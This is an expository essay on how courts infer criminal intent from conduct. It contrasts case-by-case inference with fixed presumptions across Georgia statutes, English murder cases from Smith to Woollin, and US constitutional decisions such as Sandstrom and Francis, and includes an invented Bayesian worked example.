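# Inferring Intent from Conduct: Case-by-Case Inference and Fixed Presumptions

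## Two ways to get from an act to an intent

Most serious crimes require an intent as well as an act, and many moral judgements also depend on intent. Nobody can observe an intent directly, so courts, moral philosophers and investigators of AI systems infer it from what an agent did. They can use case-by-case inference, weighing all the circumstances of the particular act, or a fixed presumption, which is a rule that attaches an intent to every act of a given kind, such as using a deadly weapon.

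The criminal code of the US state of Georgia contains both approaches. Under section 16-2-5 of the Georgia Code, *Presumption that sound person intends natural and probable consequences of acts* (2026), the law presumes that a person of sound mind intends "the natural and probable consequences of his acts", but this presumption can be rebutted. Under section 16-2-6, *Intention a question of fact* (2026), the law does not presume criminal intention, but the judge or jury may find it from "the words, conduct, demeanor, motive, and all other circumstances connected with the act".

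The second rule is the older statute. The 2019 edition of the Georgia Code traces it to an 1833 law, while the 2020 edition lists no enactment of the presumption before 1968. The 1968 legislation also created two other presumptions that come before this one in the reasoning. Under *Presumption of Sound Mind and Discretion* (2021), the law presumes that everyone is of sound mind, and under *Presumption that acts of sound person willful* (2018), it presumes that a sound person's acts are the product of that person's will. On paper, a prosecutor who proves only that the accused pulled a trigger can use the three presumptions in sequence to establish an intent to kill.

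The accused can attack any link. In *Smith v. The State*, which the Georgia Supreme Court decided in 2008, a man who had shot his wife claimed he was sleepwalking. He was attacking the middle link, because a sleepwalker does not will his movements. The court reversed his conviction because the trial judge had forced the claim into an insanity defence, which Smith then had to prove.

There are at least two ways to read the sections as consistent. In *Skrine v. State*, Hall (1979), writing for the same court, read them together only as permission to infer intent. Another reading is that they apply to different things. "Criminal intention" might mean the absence of provocation or justification, so a juror could presume the intent to kill but would still have to find that absence from the evidence. In *Francis v. Franklin* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court thought a juror might well understand the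 words that way, and it held that a Georgia jury instruction based on the two sections was unconstitutional.

### Intent and its neighbours

Take an invented case. A man fires a pistol at another man from two metres away, and the victim dies.

A shooter intends the death if he aims at it, as an end or as a means. If he hates the victim and simply wants him dead, the death is his end. If he shoots to inherit the victim's house, the death is a means, and he intends it just as much. A rough test is whether he would count the shot as a failure if the victim lived, as he would in both cases.

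The hatred and the house are motives, the reasons he acts. Motive is different from intent. A man who shoots a dying friend to end his pain has a kind motive but still intends to kill. Motive can still help a jury infer intent, which is why it appears in Georgia's list of things a jury may consider.

Now suppose the shooter wants to destroy a phone that the victim is holding against his chest. He knows that the bullet will go through the phone and almost certainly kill the victim. The death would not help his plan, and he would be content if the victim survived. He has oblique intent, which means that he brings about a result he does not aim at but knows to be practically certain. Knowledge is this awareness, and it covers facts, such as the gun being loaded, as well as results. Some legal systems treat knowledge of a practically certain result as a form of intent, and others list it as a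 separate mental state.

In another version, he fires past the victim's ear to frighten him, knowing the shot may hit him. That is recklessness, which is enough for some crimes. The Georgia Code's *"Crime" Defined* (2022) requires an act joined with either intention or criminal negligence, which includes "reckless disregard for the safety of others". A man who honestly believes the pistol is empty has none of these states of mind towards the death, though he may have been very careless.

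A camera in the room would record almost the same thing in every version, so an observer needs something beyond the film to tell them apart. A mathematical proof shows that an observer cannot determine an agent's goal from its behaviour without adding assumptions.

### Who has to prove what

A presumption links two facts. Once the prosecution proves a basic fact, here the shot, the rule supplies a second, here the intent to kill. Lawyers distinguish several strengths of presumption, which differ mostly in who has to prove what after the shot is established.

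The strongest is the conclusive presumption. As the U.S. Supreme Court put it in *Francis*, it removes intent from the case once the prosecution has proved the basic fact, so neither side bears a burden of proof on intent. In effect the rule redefines the crime, so that firing the shot is enough. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Johnson*, the trial judge had told jurors in a case of attempted murder and robbery that everyone is "conclusively presumed to intend the natural and necessary consequences of his act". The judge had begun the same sentence by telling them that they *may* infer intention from conduct, so it combined the weakest rule on the scale with the strongest.

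A rebuttable presumption also requires the jury to find intent, unless the accused rebuts it. In *Ulster County Court v. Allen* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished two versions by what the accused must do to rebut the presumption. The first shifts the burden of proof, so the accused must persuade the jury that he lacked the intent. The second shifts only the burden of production. Once the accused puts forward some evidence, the prosecution must prove intent as if the presumption had never existed. The Court added that if "any" evidence is enough, the second version may have no more effect than a permissive inference.

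A permissive inference does not change the prosecution's burden. The judge tells jurors that they may conclude from the shot that the accused meant to kill, but do not have to. The trial judge in *Smith* said, "You may infer, if you wish to do so," and the Georgia Supreme Court found no error on this point. In another Georgia case, *Thaw v. State*, the judge told jurors that whether to draw the inference was entirely up to them, and that it placed no burden on the accused.

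Open weighing, where no rule singles out any fact, is at the far end. New Mexico's standard jury instruction, NMOneSource's *General criminal intent*, requires the state to prove intentional action beyond a reasonable doubt and lets jurors infer it from all the surrounding circumstances, including the means used and anything the defendant said. This differs little in practice from a permissive inference, in which the judge points to a particular fact and jurors may give it extra weight for that reason.

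Catholic canon lawyers have old names for the two approaches. The *Code of Canon Law*, in IntraText's edition, defines a presumption as "a probable conjecture about an uncertain matter". A presumption of law is established by the law itself and shifts the burden of proof from the party it favors to the other side. A human presumption is formed by the judge, who may base it only on a definite fact directly connected with the dispute. Catholic Online's encyclopedia entry *Presumption* gives the Latin terms, *juris* for the first and *judicis* or *hominis* (of the judge, or of man) for the second. Canonists also graded the judge's presumptions by strength, from vehement through probable to rash, and told judges to reject the rash ones.

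Secular courts use the same distinction. In Sri Lanka, a trial judge told a murder jury that "the law says that a person intends the natural consequences of his acts". Jurors who hear that "the law says" something are unlikely to feel free to disagree with it. The jury convicted, and the accused was sentenced to death. In *Alo Singho v. Attorney-General* (1983), the Sri Lanka Court of Appeal had to decide whether the maxim was a presumption of law or of fact, and it held that the judge had seriously misdirected the jury.

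### Generalisations on both sides

Case-by-case inference needs generalisations about people too. In *Parsons v. State*, a 1915 Georgia case published by Counsel Stack, the accused had pointed a gun at a man with whom he was angry, and the court held that the jury could infer that he pointed it intentionally. The court added that he had denied pointing the gun at all and had never claimed that he did so by accident. This reasoning draws on the facts of one case, but it works only if angry people who point guns usually mean to, and if people with an innocent explanation usually offer it.

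*Ulster County* involved both kinds of generalisation. Police had stopped a car carrying three men and a 16-year-old girl, and two large loaded handguns were sticking out of the girl's open handbag. A New York statute made the presence of a gun in a car evidence that everyone in it possessed the gun, and possession in the relevant sense included an intent to control the weapon. The legislature had fixed that generalisation in advance for all cars. The majority then added its own generalisation for this car, that a teenage girl travelling with three adult men was the least likely of the four to be carrying two heavy pistols. The four dissenting justices rejected even the statute's generalisation, because they thought mere presence in a car with a handgun did not make it more likely than not that a person possessed it.

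The methods differ in who fixes the generalisation, when they fix it, and whether the facts of the case can defeat it. The New York presumption was permissive, and the jury treated it that way. Given almost identical instructions, it convicted all four defendants of possessing the handguns but acquitted them of possessing a machine gun and heroin in the boot. If the presumption had been conclusive, the jury could not have treated the two groups of items differently.

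Courts therefore test the two kinds of rule differently. The U.S. Supreme Court judges a permissive inference on the facts of the particular case, but a mandatory presumption on its accuracy "in the run of cases". It gave the example of Timothy Leary, a Harvard professor whom customs inspectors stopped in Texas with marijuana in his car. A statute allowed the jury to presume that he knew the drug had been illegally imported, unless he explained his possession to the jury's satisfaction. Leary was well educated and had just come back from the Mexican side of the border, so someone judging his case alone might well have concluded that he knew. The court still rejected the presumption in 1969, because most people who possessed marijuana would not have known where it came from.

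Georgia's presumption rests on the generalisation that a normal defendant, more often than not, intends the natural and probable consequences of his conduct. Few people would dispute this in the abstract, and Hall treated it as obvious, citing an earlier case but no data. But a generalisation that holds more often than not can still have a great many exceptions, and how much harm they do depends on which rule the court applies.

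### The same facts under each rule

Numbers make this easier to see. The ones below are invented.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 shots fired at another person from two metres come from someone who intends to kill. Before the jury hears anything else, the odds of intent are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. It then learns that the shooter at once called an ambulance. Some people who mean to kill do this, perhaps from panic or to look innocent, but suppose that only 5% of them do, against 40% of those who did not mean to kill. The call is then one eighth as probable if the intent was present as if it was absent. That figure, 1 to 8, is its likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

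new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 4/1 × 1/8 = 1/2

Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of 1/(1 + 2), or one third. Counting the people gives the same answer. An ambulance is called by 4 of the 80 who meant to kill and 8 of the 20 who did not, so 4 of the 12 callers, or one third, meant to kill.

| Rule | The jury knows only of the shot | The jury also knows of the call |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive presumption | It must find intent | It must find intent; the call is irrelevant |
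| Rebuttable, accused must prove lack of intent as more likely than not | It must find intent | It finds no intent, since his account is two-thirds probable |
| Rebuttable, accused must produce some evidence | It must find intent | The presumption drops out, and the prosecution fails at one third |
| Permissive inference | It may infer intent, but one chance in five of error remains | It may still consider the inference, which is now hard to defend |
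| Open weighing | It decides for itself, with the same one in five | It decides for itself, at one third |

Courts do not put a number on "beyond a reasonable doubt", but few lawyers would put it as low as 80%. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ulster County*, the prosecution may use an inference that is only more likely than not as part of its case, but a presumption it relies on alone must support guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. If the shot is the only evidence, a jury that weighs the evidence freely should therefore acquit, while a jury under any of the first three rules has to find intent.

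The two rebuttable rules agree about the ambulance call only because the call is strong evidence. If it were weaker, with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 2, the odds of intent would fall only to 2 to 1, a probability of two thirds. Under the lighter rule, the shooter has produced some evidence, so the prosecution must prove intent, and two thirds is too low to prove it. Under the heavier rule, he has not shown that he probably lacked the intent, so the jury must find that he meant to kill, even though there is a one in three chance that he did not.

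The methods also lead to errors about different people. Of the original hundred shooters, the conclusive presumption is wrong about all 20 who did not mean to kill. If the accused must prove his lack of intent and a call is the only evidence available, 8 of those 20 are cleared because they called and the other 12 are not, while 4 callers who did mean to kill are also cleared. Open weighing with a demanding standard of proof clears everyone of intentional killing, because even among those who made no call the probability of intent is only 76 in 88, or about 86%. That result is right for the 20 but wrong for the 80 who meant to kill, who are cleared unless the prosecution finds more evidence.

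Real cases do not come with such figures, so someone has to choose them. The starting odds depend on the class of case, and would differ between shots from two metres in general, those fired after a threat, and those fired during a struggle for the gun. A legislature chooses the class once, when it writes a presumption, while a jury chooses it again in each case, usually without noticing. The likelihood ratios also need care, because pieces of evidence can overlap. If the shooter also stayed beside the victim until the ambulance came, that adds little to the evidence of the call, since people who call for help tend to stay. Multiplying by another 1 to 8 would count much of the same evidence twice.

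## The presumption that people intend the natural consequences of their acts

Georgia's presumption comes from a maxim that English judges repeated to juries for more than a century: the law presumes that a man intends the natural and probable consequences of his acts. American judges repeated it too, often without explaining how strong the presumption was. In 1960 England's highest court made the presumption conclusive in murder cases, but Parliament reversed the decision seven years later. In the United States the presumption raised a constitutional question, because a judge who tells jurors to presume intent may relieve the prosecution of its burden of proof.

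### *Smith* and the reasonable man

On the evening of 2 March 1960, Jim Smith was driving through Woolwich in London with stolen scaffolding clips in his car. Leslie Meehan, a police constable who knew him, told him to pull over. Smith began to do so but then accelerated, and Meehan held on to the side of the car for about 130 yards as it zigzagged through the traffic. Meehan hit three oncoming cars, fell under a fourth and died.

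The prosecution argued that Smith intended to cause Meehan grievous bodily harm, meaning really serious injury, but did not claim that he meant to kill him. In English law, an intent to cause such harm is enough for murder. Smith came back to the scene, where another constable heard him say, "I only wanted to shake him off," though Smith later denied saying this. At the trial he said that he was very frightened, that it all happened in seconds, and that he did not realise Meehan was still holding on.

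The trial judge told jurors to ask whether any reasonable person could have failed to see that serious harm was likely. If none could, they "may infer that that was the accused's intention". But by the end of his instructions, he no longer presented this inference as optional. He told them that Smith was guilty if he "must as a reasonable man have contemplated" that serious harm was likely and Meehan died of that harm. The jury convicted Smith of capital murder.

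The Court of Criminal Appeal reduced Smith's conviction to manslaughter and sentenced him to ten years in prison. If Smith had deliberately driven Meehan's body into the oncoming cars, the court thought, the jury could obviously infer that he intended serious injury. If he had only swerved to shake Meehan off, the jury had to consider whether he realized, in about ten seconds, how dangerous this was. The court took its account of the presumption from Lord Justice Denning's judgment in *Hosegood v Hosegood* (1950), a divorce case about whether a husband's bad conduct amounted to deserting his wife. Denning reasoned that people can usually foresee the natural consequences of what they do, so it is usually reasonable to infer that they foresaw and intended them. He wrote that the inference "may be drawn", and on some facts "must inevitably be drawn", but that it "should not be drawn" where it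 is not correct on all the facts of the particular case.

The House of Lords restored the murder conviction in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1960). Viscount Kilmuir, who gave the only reasoned speech, said that "it matters not what the accused in fact contemplated", or whether he contemplated anything. Since Smith had done something unlawful and voluntary to Meehan and was capable of forming an intent, the only remaining question was whether an ordinary, responsible man, knowing what Smith knew about the circumstances, would have expected serious injury as the natural and probable result. Kilmuir regarded the presumption as "merely another way of applying the test of the reasonable man", so only insanity, diminished responsibility or some other incapacity to form an intent could rebut it. He distinguished *Hosegood* because it concerned an actual desire to end a marriage. Denning,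 by then one of the five judges, agreed with Kilmuir in a single sentence.

Kilmuir took his principle from *The Common Law* (1881), by the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes. Holmes defined foresight as a picture of the future that people form from what they know about the present. If someone knows the present facts, and it is common knowledge what such facts lead to, Holmes saw no need to ask whether that person actually formed the picture. In one of his examples, a workman throws a heavy beam from a roof into a city street at midday. The workman knows that the street is there, and anyone of ordinary understanding would know that there are people in it. Holmes would treat him as if he had foreseen a death, whether he did or not. A workman with good reason to think that there was only a closed private yard below would not be to blame, because Holmes's test depends on what the accused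 himself knew about the circumstances.

This rested on Holmes's view that the main purpose of criminal law was to make people's outward conduct conform to rules. The law could therefore demand an average standard from everyone, including people too hasty or too dull to meet it. Holmes accepted that this sacrifices some individuals to the general good. But Kilmuir applied Holmes's standard to much less dangerous acts. The passage he quoted concerned acts that "will very certainly cause death", while Kilmuir required only "a real probability" of serious injury.

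Glanville Williams, a leading English writer on criminal law, attacked the decision in *Smith* in *Constructive Malice Revived* (1960). "Constructive malice" was an old rule that made it murder to kill someone in the course of another serious crime, even by accident, and Parliament had abolished it in 1957. Subjectivists such as Williams accept that what a reasonable person would have foreseen is good evidence of what the accused foresaw, because most people are reasonable in this respect. Their objection, which Williams pressed for decades, is that under *Smith* a jury that believed the accused had foreseen nothing still had to convict him of murder for being careless.

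The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart agreed with Holmes that a person can deserve punishment for failing to think, but only if he was able to think. Holmes asks only whether the accused fell short of what a reasonable person with ordinary capacities would have done. Hart would also ask whether this accused, with the capacities he had, could have done better. Kilmuir's exceptions for insanity and diminished responsibility partly meet Hart's point, but they would not help a sane man who panicked for ten seconds, as Smith said he did. A conclusive presumption is most likely to be wrong about people who are panicking, drunk or slow to see danger, because they do not foresee what others would.

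Three years before *Smith*, the High Court of Australia had advised judges in *Smyth v The Queen* (1957) not to mention the maxim where a crime requires a specific intent, because it was "apt to be misleading". In 1963, the court refused to follow *Smith* in *Parker v The Queen*.

### Section 8

According to Hansard (1960), the official record of Parliament, an MP asked the British Home Secretary, R. A. Butler, in November 1960 to confine murder to killings with intent to kill, and Butler replied that he had no legislation in contemplation. Many trial judges reportedly ignored *Smith* when directing juries. The Law Commission, which advises Parliament on law reform, eventually proposed reversing the decision, and Parliament did so in section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967. Under that section, a court or jury "shall not be bound in law to infer" that someone intended or foresaw a result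 merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of his actions. It must decide whether the person did so "by reference to all the evidence", drawing whatever inferences seem proper. The minister in charge, Dick Taverne, told the Commons that the clause would reverse *Smith* and apply a subjective test to murder and other crimes, according to Hansard (1967).

Section 8 removed the conclusive presumption but allowed the inference. A jury can still reason that the act was so dangerous that the accused must have known what it would do. But the section does not define intent. It treats "intended" and "foresaw" as two things a jury might have to find, without explaining how they are related. If a jury decides, on all the evidence, that the accused foresaw a death but did not want it, the section does not settle whether he intended it. The English courts spent the next thirty years considering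 whether foresight can ever be enough and, if so, how sure the accused must have been.

### From high probability to virtual certainty

Pearl Hyam feared that her former lover was about to marry a Mrs Booth. One night, after making sure he was not at Booth's house, Hyam set it on fire with petrol while Booth and her three children were asleep. Two of the children died. Hyam said she had only wanted to frighten Booth. The trial judge told the jury that if Hyam knew it was highly probable that the fire would cause serious injury, the prosecution "will have established the necessary intent".

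The direction complied with section 8, since it asked what Hyam herself knew. But it also introduced a new fixed rule, which treated everyone who knows that serious harm is highly probable as intending it. The House of Lords upheld her conviction in 1974 by three votes to two, and the three gave different reasons. One accepted high probability as the test, another thought that probability was enough, and Lord Hailsham relied on her having deliberately exposed people to a serious risk. As a case note published that year in *Notes Of Cases* observed, Hailsham distinguished in theory between knowing that a result is highly probable and intending it. In practice he undermined the distinction by also accepting an intention to expose someone to the risk as sufficient.

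Tests like these cover a wide range of conduct. When the House of Lords returned to the problem in *R v Moloney* (1985), Lord Bridge gave the example of a driver who overtakes on a narrow lane despite seeing a serious risk of hitting an oncoming cyclist. The driver is reckless, and if the cyclist dies he has committed a serious crime, but few people would call him a murderer.

Alistair Moloney was a 22-year-old soldier on leave who, by all accounts, loved his stepfather. After a family party, when both were drunk, they argued about who could load and draw a shotgun faster. Moloney fetched two guns. He loaded first, pulled the trigger on his empty barrel and told his stepfather that he had lost. His stepfather said he had not thought Moloney had the guts, and dared him to pull the other trigger. Moloney pulled it from about six feet away and killed him. "I didn't aim the gun," he told the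 police. "I just pulled the trigger and he was dead."

The trial judge took his definition of intent from *Archbold*, the standard handbook for criminal courts. Under that definition, a person intends a result if he "foresees that it will probably happen", whether he wants it or not. After four hours, the jury asked the judge to clarify intent. He told them to decide from what Moloney had done and said and from all the circumstances, and they convicted him just over an hour later.

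Bridge thought the talk of probability had distracted the jury from the simple question of whether Moloney, who was drunk, realised when he pulled the trigger that the gun was pointing at his stepfather's head. If he did, he plainly intended to kill him. If he didn't, he foresaw nothing, and the degree of probability was irrelevant. The Lords replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter. Bridge held that foresight is evidence of intent and never a legal substitute for it, and he wanted courts to speak here of inferences rather than presumptions.

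He advised judges to leave intent undefined wherever they could. In the rare cases that needed more, they should ask jurors whether death or serious injury was a natural consequence of the act, and whether the accused foresaw it as one. If the answer to both was yes, jurors could properly infer intent. Lord Hailsham agreed and added "the pious hope" that the Lords would not have to decide again that foresight is different from intention, but they had to return to the subject within a year.

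In *R v Hancock and Shankland* (1986), two striking miners pushed a concrete block from a bridge onto the road below, where a taxi was taking another miner to work. The block hit the taxi and killed the driver. The men said they had only meant to block the road and frighten the passenger. The judge put Bridge's two questions to the jury, which convicted them of murder.

The word "natural" was the problem. Bridge had explained it as what follows in the ordinary course of events unless something unexpected prevents it, and he said elsewhere in his speech that the probability must be "little short of overwhelming". Jurors heard neither explanation, and in ordinary English a natural consequence need not be likely. A broken wrist is a natural consequence of slipping on ice, but most people who slip do not break a wrist. A jury could therefore think the miners knew that a death was a natural consequence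 of dropping concrete on a road, without thinking that they expected anyone to die.

The Lords agreed with the Court of Appeal that Bridge's questions were misleading, and the murder convictions did not stand. Lord Scarman wanted judges to explain that the more probable a consequence is, the more likely the accused foresaw it, and that if he foresaw it, he is more likely to have intended it. This two-step, case-by-case inference is sound as reasoning about evidence. But Scarman did not want judges to name a level of probability, so a jury that asked whether foresight of a "substantial risk" was enough would have received no answer.

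The Court of Appeal supplied an answer a few months later in *R v Nedrick* (1986). Ransford Nedrick, who had a grudge against Viola Foreshaw, poured paraffin into her house and set it alight, killing one of her children. As in Hyam's trial, the trial judge directed the jury in terms of high probability. On appeal, Lord Lane wrote a model direction for cases in which the accused may not have wanted the result. Under this direction, jurors could not infer intent unless they were sure that death or serious injury was "a virtual certainty (barring some unforeseen intervention)" as a result of what the accused did, and that the accused appreciated this.

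The House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998) confirmed this test. Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing his skull. The prosecution accepted that he did not want to kill or seriously injure the boy. The trial judge first gave Lane's direction, but the next day he told jurors that they could find intent if Woollin had realised there was "a substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords quashed the murder conviction and substituted manslaughter, because that phrase had "blurred the line between intention and recklessness". The earlier, correct direction did not cure the error, because jurors cannot know which of two statements of the law is right.

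There are good reasons for putting the line so high. Bridge pointed out that likelihood is a matter of degree and that nobody can measure it precisely in human affairs. Different juries would therefore draw a line at "probable" or "highly probable" in different places. Virtual certainty is at the end of the scale, where there is less room for disagreement. It also corresponds to a real difference in what the accused chooses. Someone who takes a 70% risk of killing can still plan and hope to get what he wants without a death. The man who shoots through a phone held against another man's chest cannot realistically hope for this, because he cannot picture succeeding without killing him. German courts accept a much lower degree of foresight if the accused reconciled himself to the result.

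The high threshold also has a drawback. Suppose a terrorist plants a time bomb in a public building, gives a warning so that everyone can leave, and knows that bomb-disposal experts will try to defuse it. If one of them dies, the terrorist may not be guilty of murder under *Woollin*, because he did not regard the death as virtually certain. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, found this tolerable because a manslaughter conviction can also bring a life sentence.

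The prosecution had argued that such a fixed threshold conflicts with section 8 because it stops jurors from considering all the evidence. Steyn answered that Lane's direction only states what jurors have to find. They still use all the evidence to decide whether the accused appreciated that the harm was virtually certain. The distinction is fair, and it separates *Woollin* from *Smith*. Both decisions use a general rule, but the rule in *Smith* starts from the outward act, while the rule in *Woollin* starts from something in the accused's mind that the prosecution has to prove in each case.

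### Is virtual certainty evidence of intent or a form of it?

The speeches can be read as treating foresight either as evidence of intent or, when the result is virtually certain, as intent itself. Bridge treated foresight as evidence, yet he also gave the example of a man who boards a plane at London airport to escape pursuit, knowing that it is bound for Manchester. The man "conclusively demonstrates" his intention to go to Manchester, although it is the last place he wants to be. *Woollin: more on foresight and all that* points out that results foreseen as morally certain therefore become an exception to Bridge's own rule. Steyn said the effect of Lane's direction was that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", which sounds like a definition. He also changed Lane's word "infer" to "find", as Williams and other academics had suggested. Jurors infer one thing from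 another, so "infer" implied that intent was something beyond foresight of virtual certainty.

But Steyn kept the rest of the direction, under which jurors are "not entitled" to find intent *unless* the accused appreciated the virtual certainty. This makes appreciation necessary in cases where nobody claims that the accused aimed at the harm, but it does not establish that appreciation is sufficient.

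In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal considered whether foreseeing a virtually certain death amounts to intending it. According to the case summary by LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, a group of young men had robbed a youth outside a club, later forced him into a car and thrown him off a bridge into a wide river. The youth could not swim, and one of the group testified that he had told them so. The trial judge directed the jury that intent was proved if the defendants appreciated that his death was virtually certain. The Court of Appeal held that this went too far, because the law had "not yet reached a definition of intent" in those terms, but it upheld the convictions. If the defendants knew that the youth would almost certainly drown and had no intention of saving him, the court could not see how any jury could fail to find that they intended his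 death. It added that there was "very little to choose" between a rule of evidence and a rule of law once the jury has made those findings.

Suppose a jury is 98% sure that an accused appreciated that death was virtually certain, and there is no sign that he wanted it. If this appreciation is a form of intent, the jury is also 98% sure of intent. If it is only evidence of intent, the jury has to multiply 98% by the probability that someone who appreciates that death is virtually certain also intends it. If the jury puts that probability at 90%, the result is 0.98 × 0.9, or about 88%, and it might well acquit. The Court of Appeal in effect said that the probability of intent given such appreciation is always close to 100%.

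It is hard to see what the second figure could measure. If "intent" means that the accused aimed at the harm, then foresight is weak evidence of it in the cases for which Lane designed the direction. In *Woollin* the prosecution had conceded that the father did not want to injure his son seriously. A jury that believed this could not infer from his foresight that he had aimed at serious injury. The direction makes sense only if foresight of virtual certainty can itself count as intent, as Steyn's sentence implies.

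But the evidence reading has a practical use. For example, a father on the top floor of a burning building might throw his child out of the window, knowing that the fall will almost certainly cause terrible injuries but that the fire will certainly kill the child. Under the definition, he intends serious harm and needs some other defence, whereas the evidence reading lets jurors decline to find intent. Something like this happened in *R v Steane* (1947). Steane had helped the enemy in wartime to save his wife and children, and the court quashed his conviction for acting "with intent to assist the enemy", although he could hardly have doubted that his acts would assist it. Kilmuir explained *Steane* as involving an offence that required an actual desire, and Steyn also accepted that "intent" may not mean the same thing in every crime.

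But jurors have no standard for using this flexibility. If they acquit the father and convict Woollin, they are probably judging whether the act was justified and presenting their answer as a finding about intent. The Law Commission preferred to keep the flexibility, and its 2006 report *Murder, Manslaughter and Infanticide* recommended a statute under which a jury "may" find intent where the accused thought the result virtually certain.

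### The American cases

American courts treated the maxim as a question about the burden of proof. Joseph Morissette had collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range in Michigan and sold them as scrap for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge would not let the jury consider this, because the intent to steal "is presumed by his own act". In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction. The Court reasoned that a presumption he could not rebut would in effect remove intent from the crime and conflict with the presumption of innocence, which applies to every element of the offence.

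The Supreme Court considered the maxim again in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), a prosecution of plasterboard manufacturers for fixing prices. The companies had been telling one another their prices, they said, to comply with another law, which allows a seller to match a competitor's lower price. The trial judge told jurors that if these exchanges had affected prices, the law presumed that the companies intended that effect. The Supreme Court held that an effect on prices could be evidence of intent, but that the jury still had to decide whether the companies intended it. The Court nevertheless required less of prosecutors than English courts do in murder cases. It accepted that knowing the *probable* effects of the exchanges could be enough for criminal liability, without proof that the companies aimed at them.

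Both of these were federal prosecutions, but most American murder trials take place in state courts, where the Court addressed the maxim under the Constitution. In *In re Winship* (1970), it had held that due process requires the prosecution to prove beyond a reasonable doubt every fact that makes up the crime. *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) applied this rule to the maxim. David Sandstrom had confessed to killing Annie Jessen, but he denied that he did so "purposely or knowingly", as Montana's most serious category of homicide required. His lawyer relied on two court-appointed mental health experts to argue that a personality disorder, made worse by alcohol, had prevented Sandstrom from having either state of mind. The judge instructed the jury that "the law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts". The jury convicted Sandstrom, and he received a 100-year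 sentence.

The Montana Supreme Court upheld the instruction because state law required Sandstrom only to produce some evidence that he lacked the intent. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed unanimously. *Presumptive Intent Jury Instructions After Sandstrom* (1980), a *Wisconsin Law Review* note, explains that the Court considered how a reasonable juror could have understood the instruction. The jurors had never heard the state court's explanation, and nobody told them that they could choose whether to infer intent. A dictionary that the Court consulted defined "presume" as "to suppose to be true without proof". Jurors could therefore have thought that they had to find intent regardless of the evidence, or that they had to find it unless Sandstrom persuaded them otherwise. The instruction was unconstitutional because jurors could have read it in either of these ways, and both would relieve the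 prosecution of part of its burden.

Many states responded by adding that the presumption could be rebutted. The Court considered this version in *Francis v. Franklin* (1985), the Georgia case. Raymond Franklin, a prisoner, had taken a guard's pistol and escaped during a visit to a dentist. He knocked at the door of 72-year-old Claude Collie and demanded his car keys. Collie slammed the door, the pistol went off, and the bullet passed through the door and killed him. Franklin said that the slamming door had made him fire by accident. The judge told jurors that a person of sound mind "is presumed to intend the natural and probable consequences of his acts", and added that "the presumption may be rebutted". The jurors asked the judge to repeat his instructions on intent and accident. Ten minutes after hearing them again, they found Franklin guilty, and he was sentenced to death.

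By five votes to four, the Court held that the added words did not save the instruction. Suppose a juror thinks it as likely as not that the slamming door made Franklin fire. That juror has a reasonable doubt about intent and must acquit him of murder if the prosecution has to prove it. But if the juror has to presume intent until someone rebuts it, an even chance of an accident does not seem to be a rebuttal, so the juror convicts. "May be rebutted" also suggests that someone must rebut the presumption, and in a criminal trial that can only be the accused. The judge had told jurors elsewhere that the prosecution must prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, but this did not solve the problem. A juror could still think that the prosecution proves intent when it proves the shot and the accused fails to rebut the presumption.

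Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, thought that jurors listen to the instructions as a whole and do not take them apart as lawyers do. He also relied on the next sentence, in which the judge said that nobody "will be presumed to act with criminal intention". His account of how people listen is reasonable, but it does not show that these jurors understood the point, and they had asked to hear this part again.

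The objection does not apply to a permissive inference, because the juror in the example can still acquit. The Court will reject a permissive instruction only if reason and common sense do not support the inference on the facts. It developed this requirement largely in cases about drugs and guns. Massachusetts's guidance to its judges, *Presumption* (2009), tells them to avoid the word "presumption" when they mean a permissible inference, even if the statute uses it. If a statute makes one fact "prima facie evidence" of another, the judge is to tell jurors that they may infer the second fact from the first.

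The Court in *Sandstrom* did not rule on the lightest kind of rebuttable presumption, which requires the accused only to produce some evidence. The *Wisconsin Law Review* note argued against it because a judge in a criminal trial cannot direct the jury to convict. An instruction that requires jurors to find intent if the accused offers no evidence does much the same thing for one element of the crime. The note recommended that judges stop giving such instructions altogether.

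One of the note's examples shows how a presumption can be stronger than it looks. Under Wisconsin's standard murder instruction, the law presumed intent "when there are no circumstances to rebut or prevent the presumption". In *Hughes v. Matthews* (1978), the trial judge gave this instruction after excluding psychiatric evidence that the accused was unable to form the intent. The jury was told that the presumption could be rebutted, but did not hear the evidence that might have rebutted it. A federal appeals court held that the instruction and the exclusion together amounted to a conclusive presumption.

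### Whether "may" changes verdicts

Critics of permissive inferences doubt that it makes much difference whether a judge tells jurors they "may" or "must" draw an inference. Jurors pay attention when a judge singles out an inference, and they might draw it whichever word the judge uses. The Supreme Court expressed this worry in *Morissette*, saying that a presumption that permits jurors to assume intent from an isolated fact would "prejudge a conclusion which the jury should reach of its own volition".

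Juries do not give reasons, and each hears only one trial, so only experiments with mock jurors can deliberately compare the same case under different instructions. Real trials occasionally allow that comparison by accident, and the best example is *R v Philpot* (1912), one of the cases on which Kilmuir relied in *Smith*. Philpot had strangled his wife and said that something had snapped in his head. The foreman told the judge that the jury was "unanimously and emphatically" of the opinion that Philpot did not realise the consequences at the moment of the act. The judge asked the jurors to think again, explaining that the law holds a man to intend the consequences of his act, and they found him guilty of murder. The jurors and the evidence were the same both times, so it is hard to explain the murder verdict by anything except the presumption. But the instruction was mandatory, so the case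 does not show what the jurors would have done if the judge had said only that they may infer intent.

The verdict in *Ulster County* suggests that jurors can use the freedom that "may" gives them. The jury convicted over the handguns but not over the machine gun or the heroin, so it did not treat the inference as automatic. But all the charges concerned possession, and the position of the objects helped jurors distinguish between them. A jury deciding between murder and manslaughter for a single shot has less to guide it.

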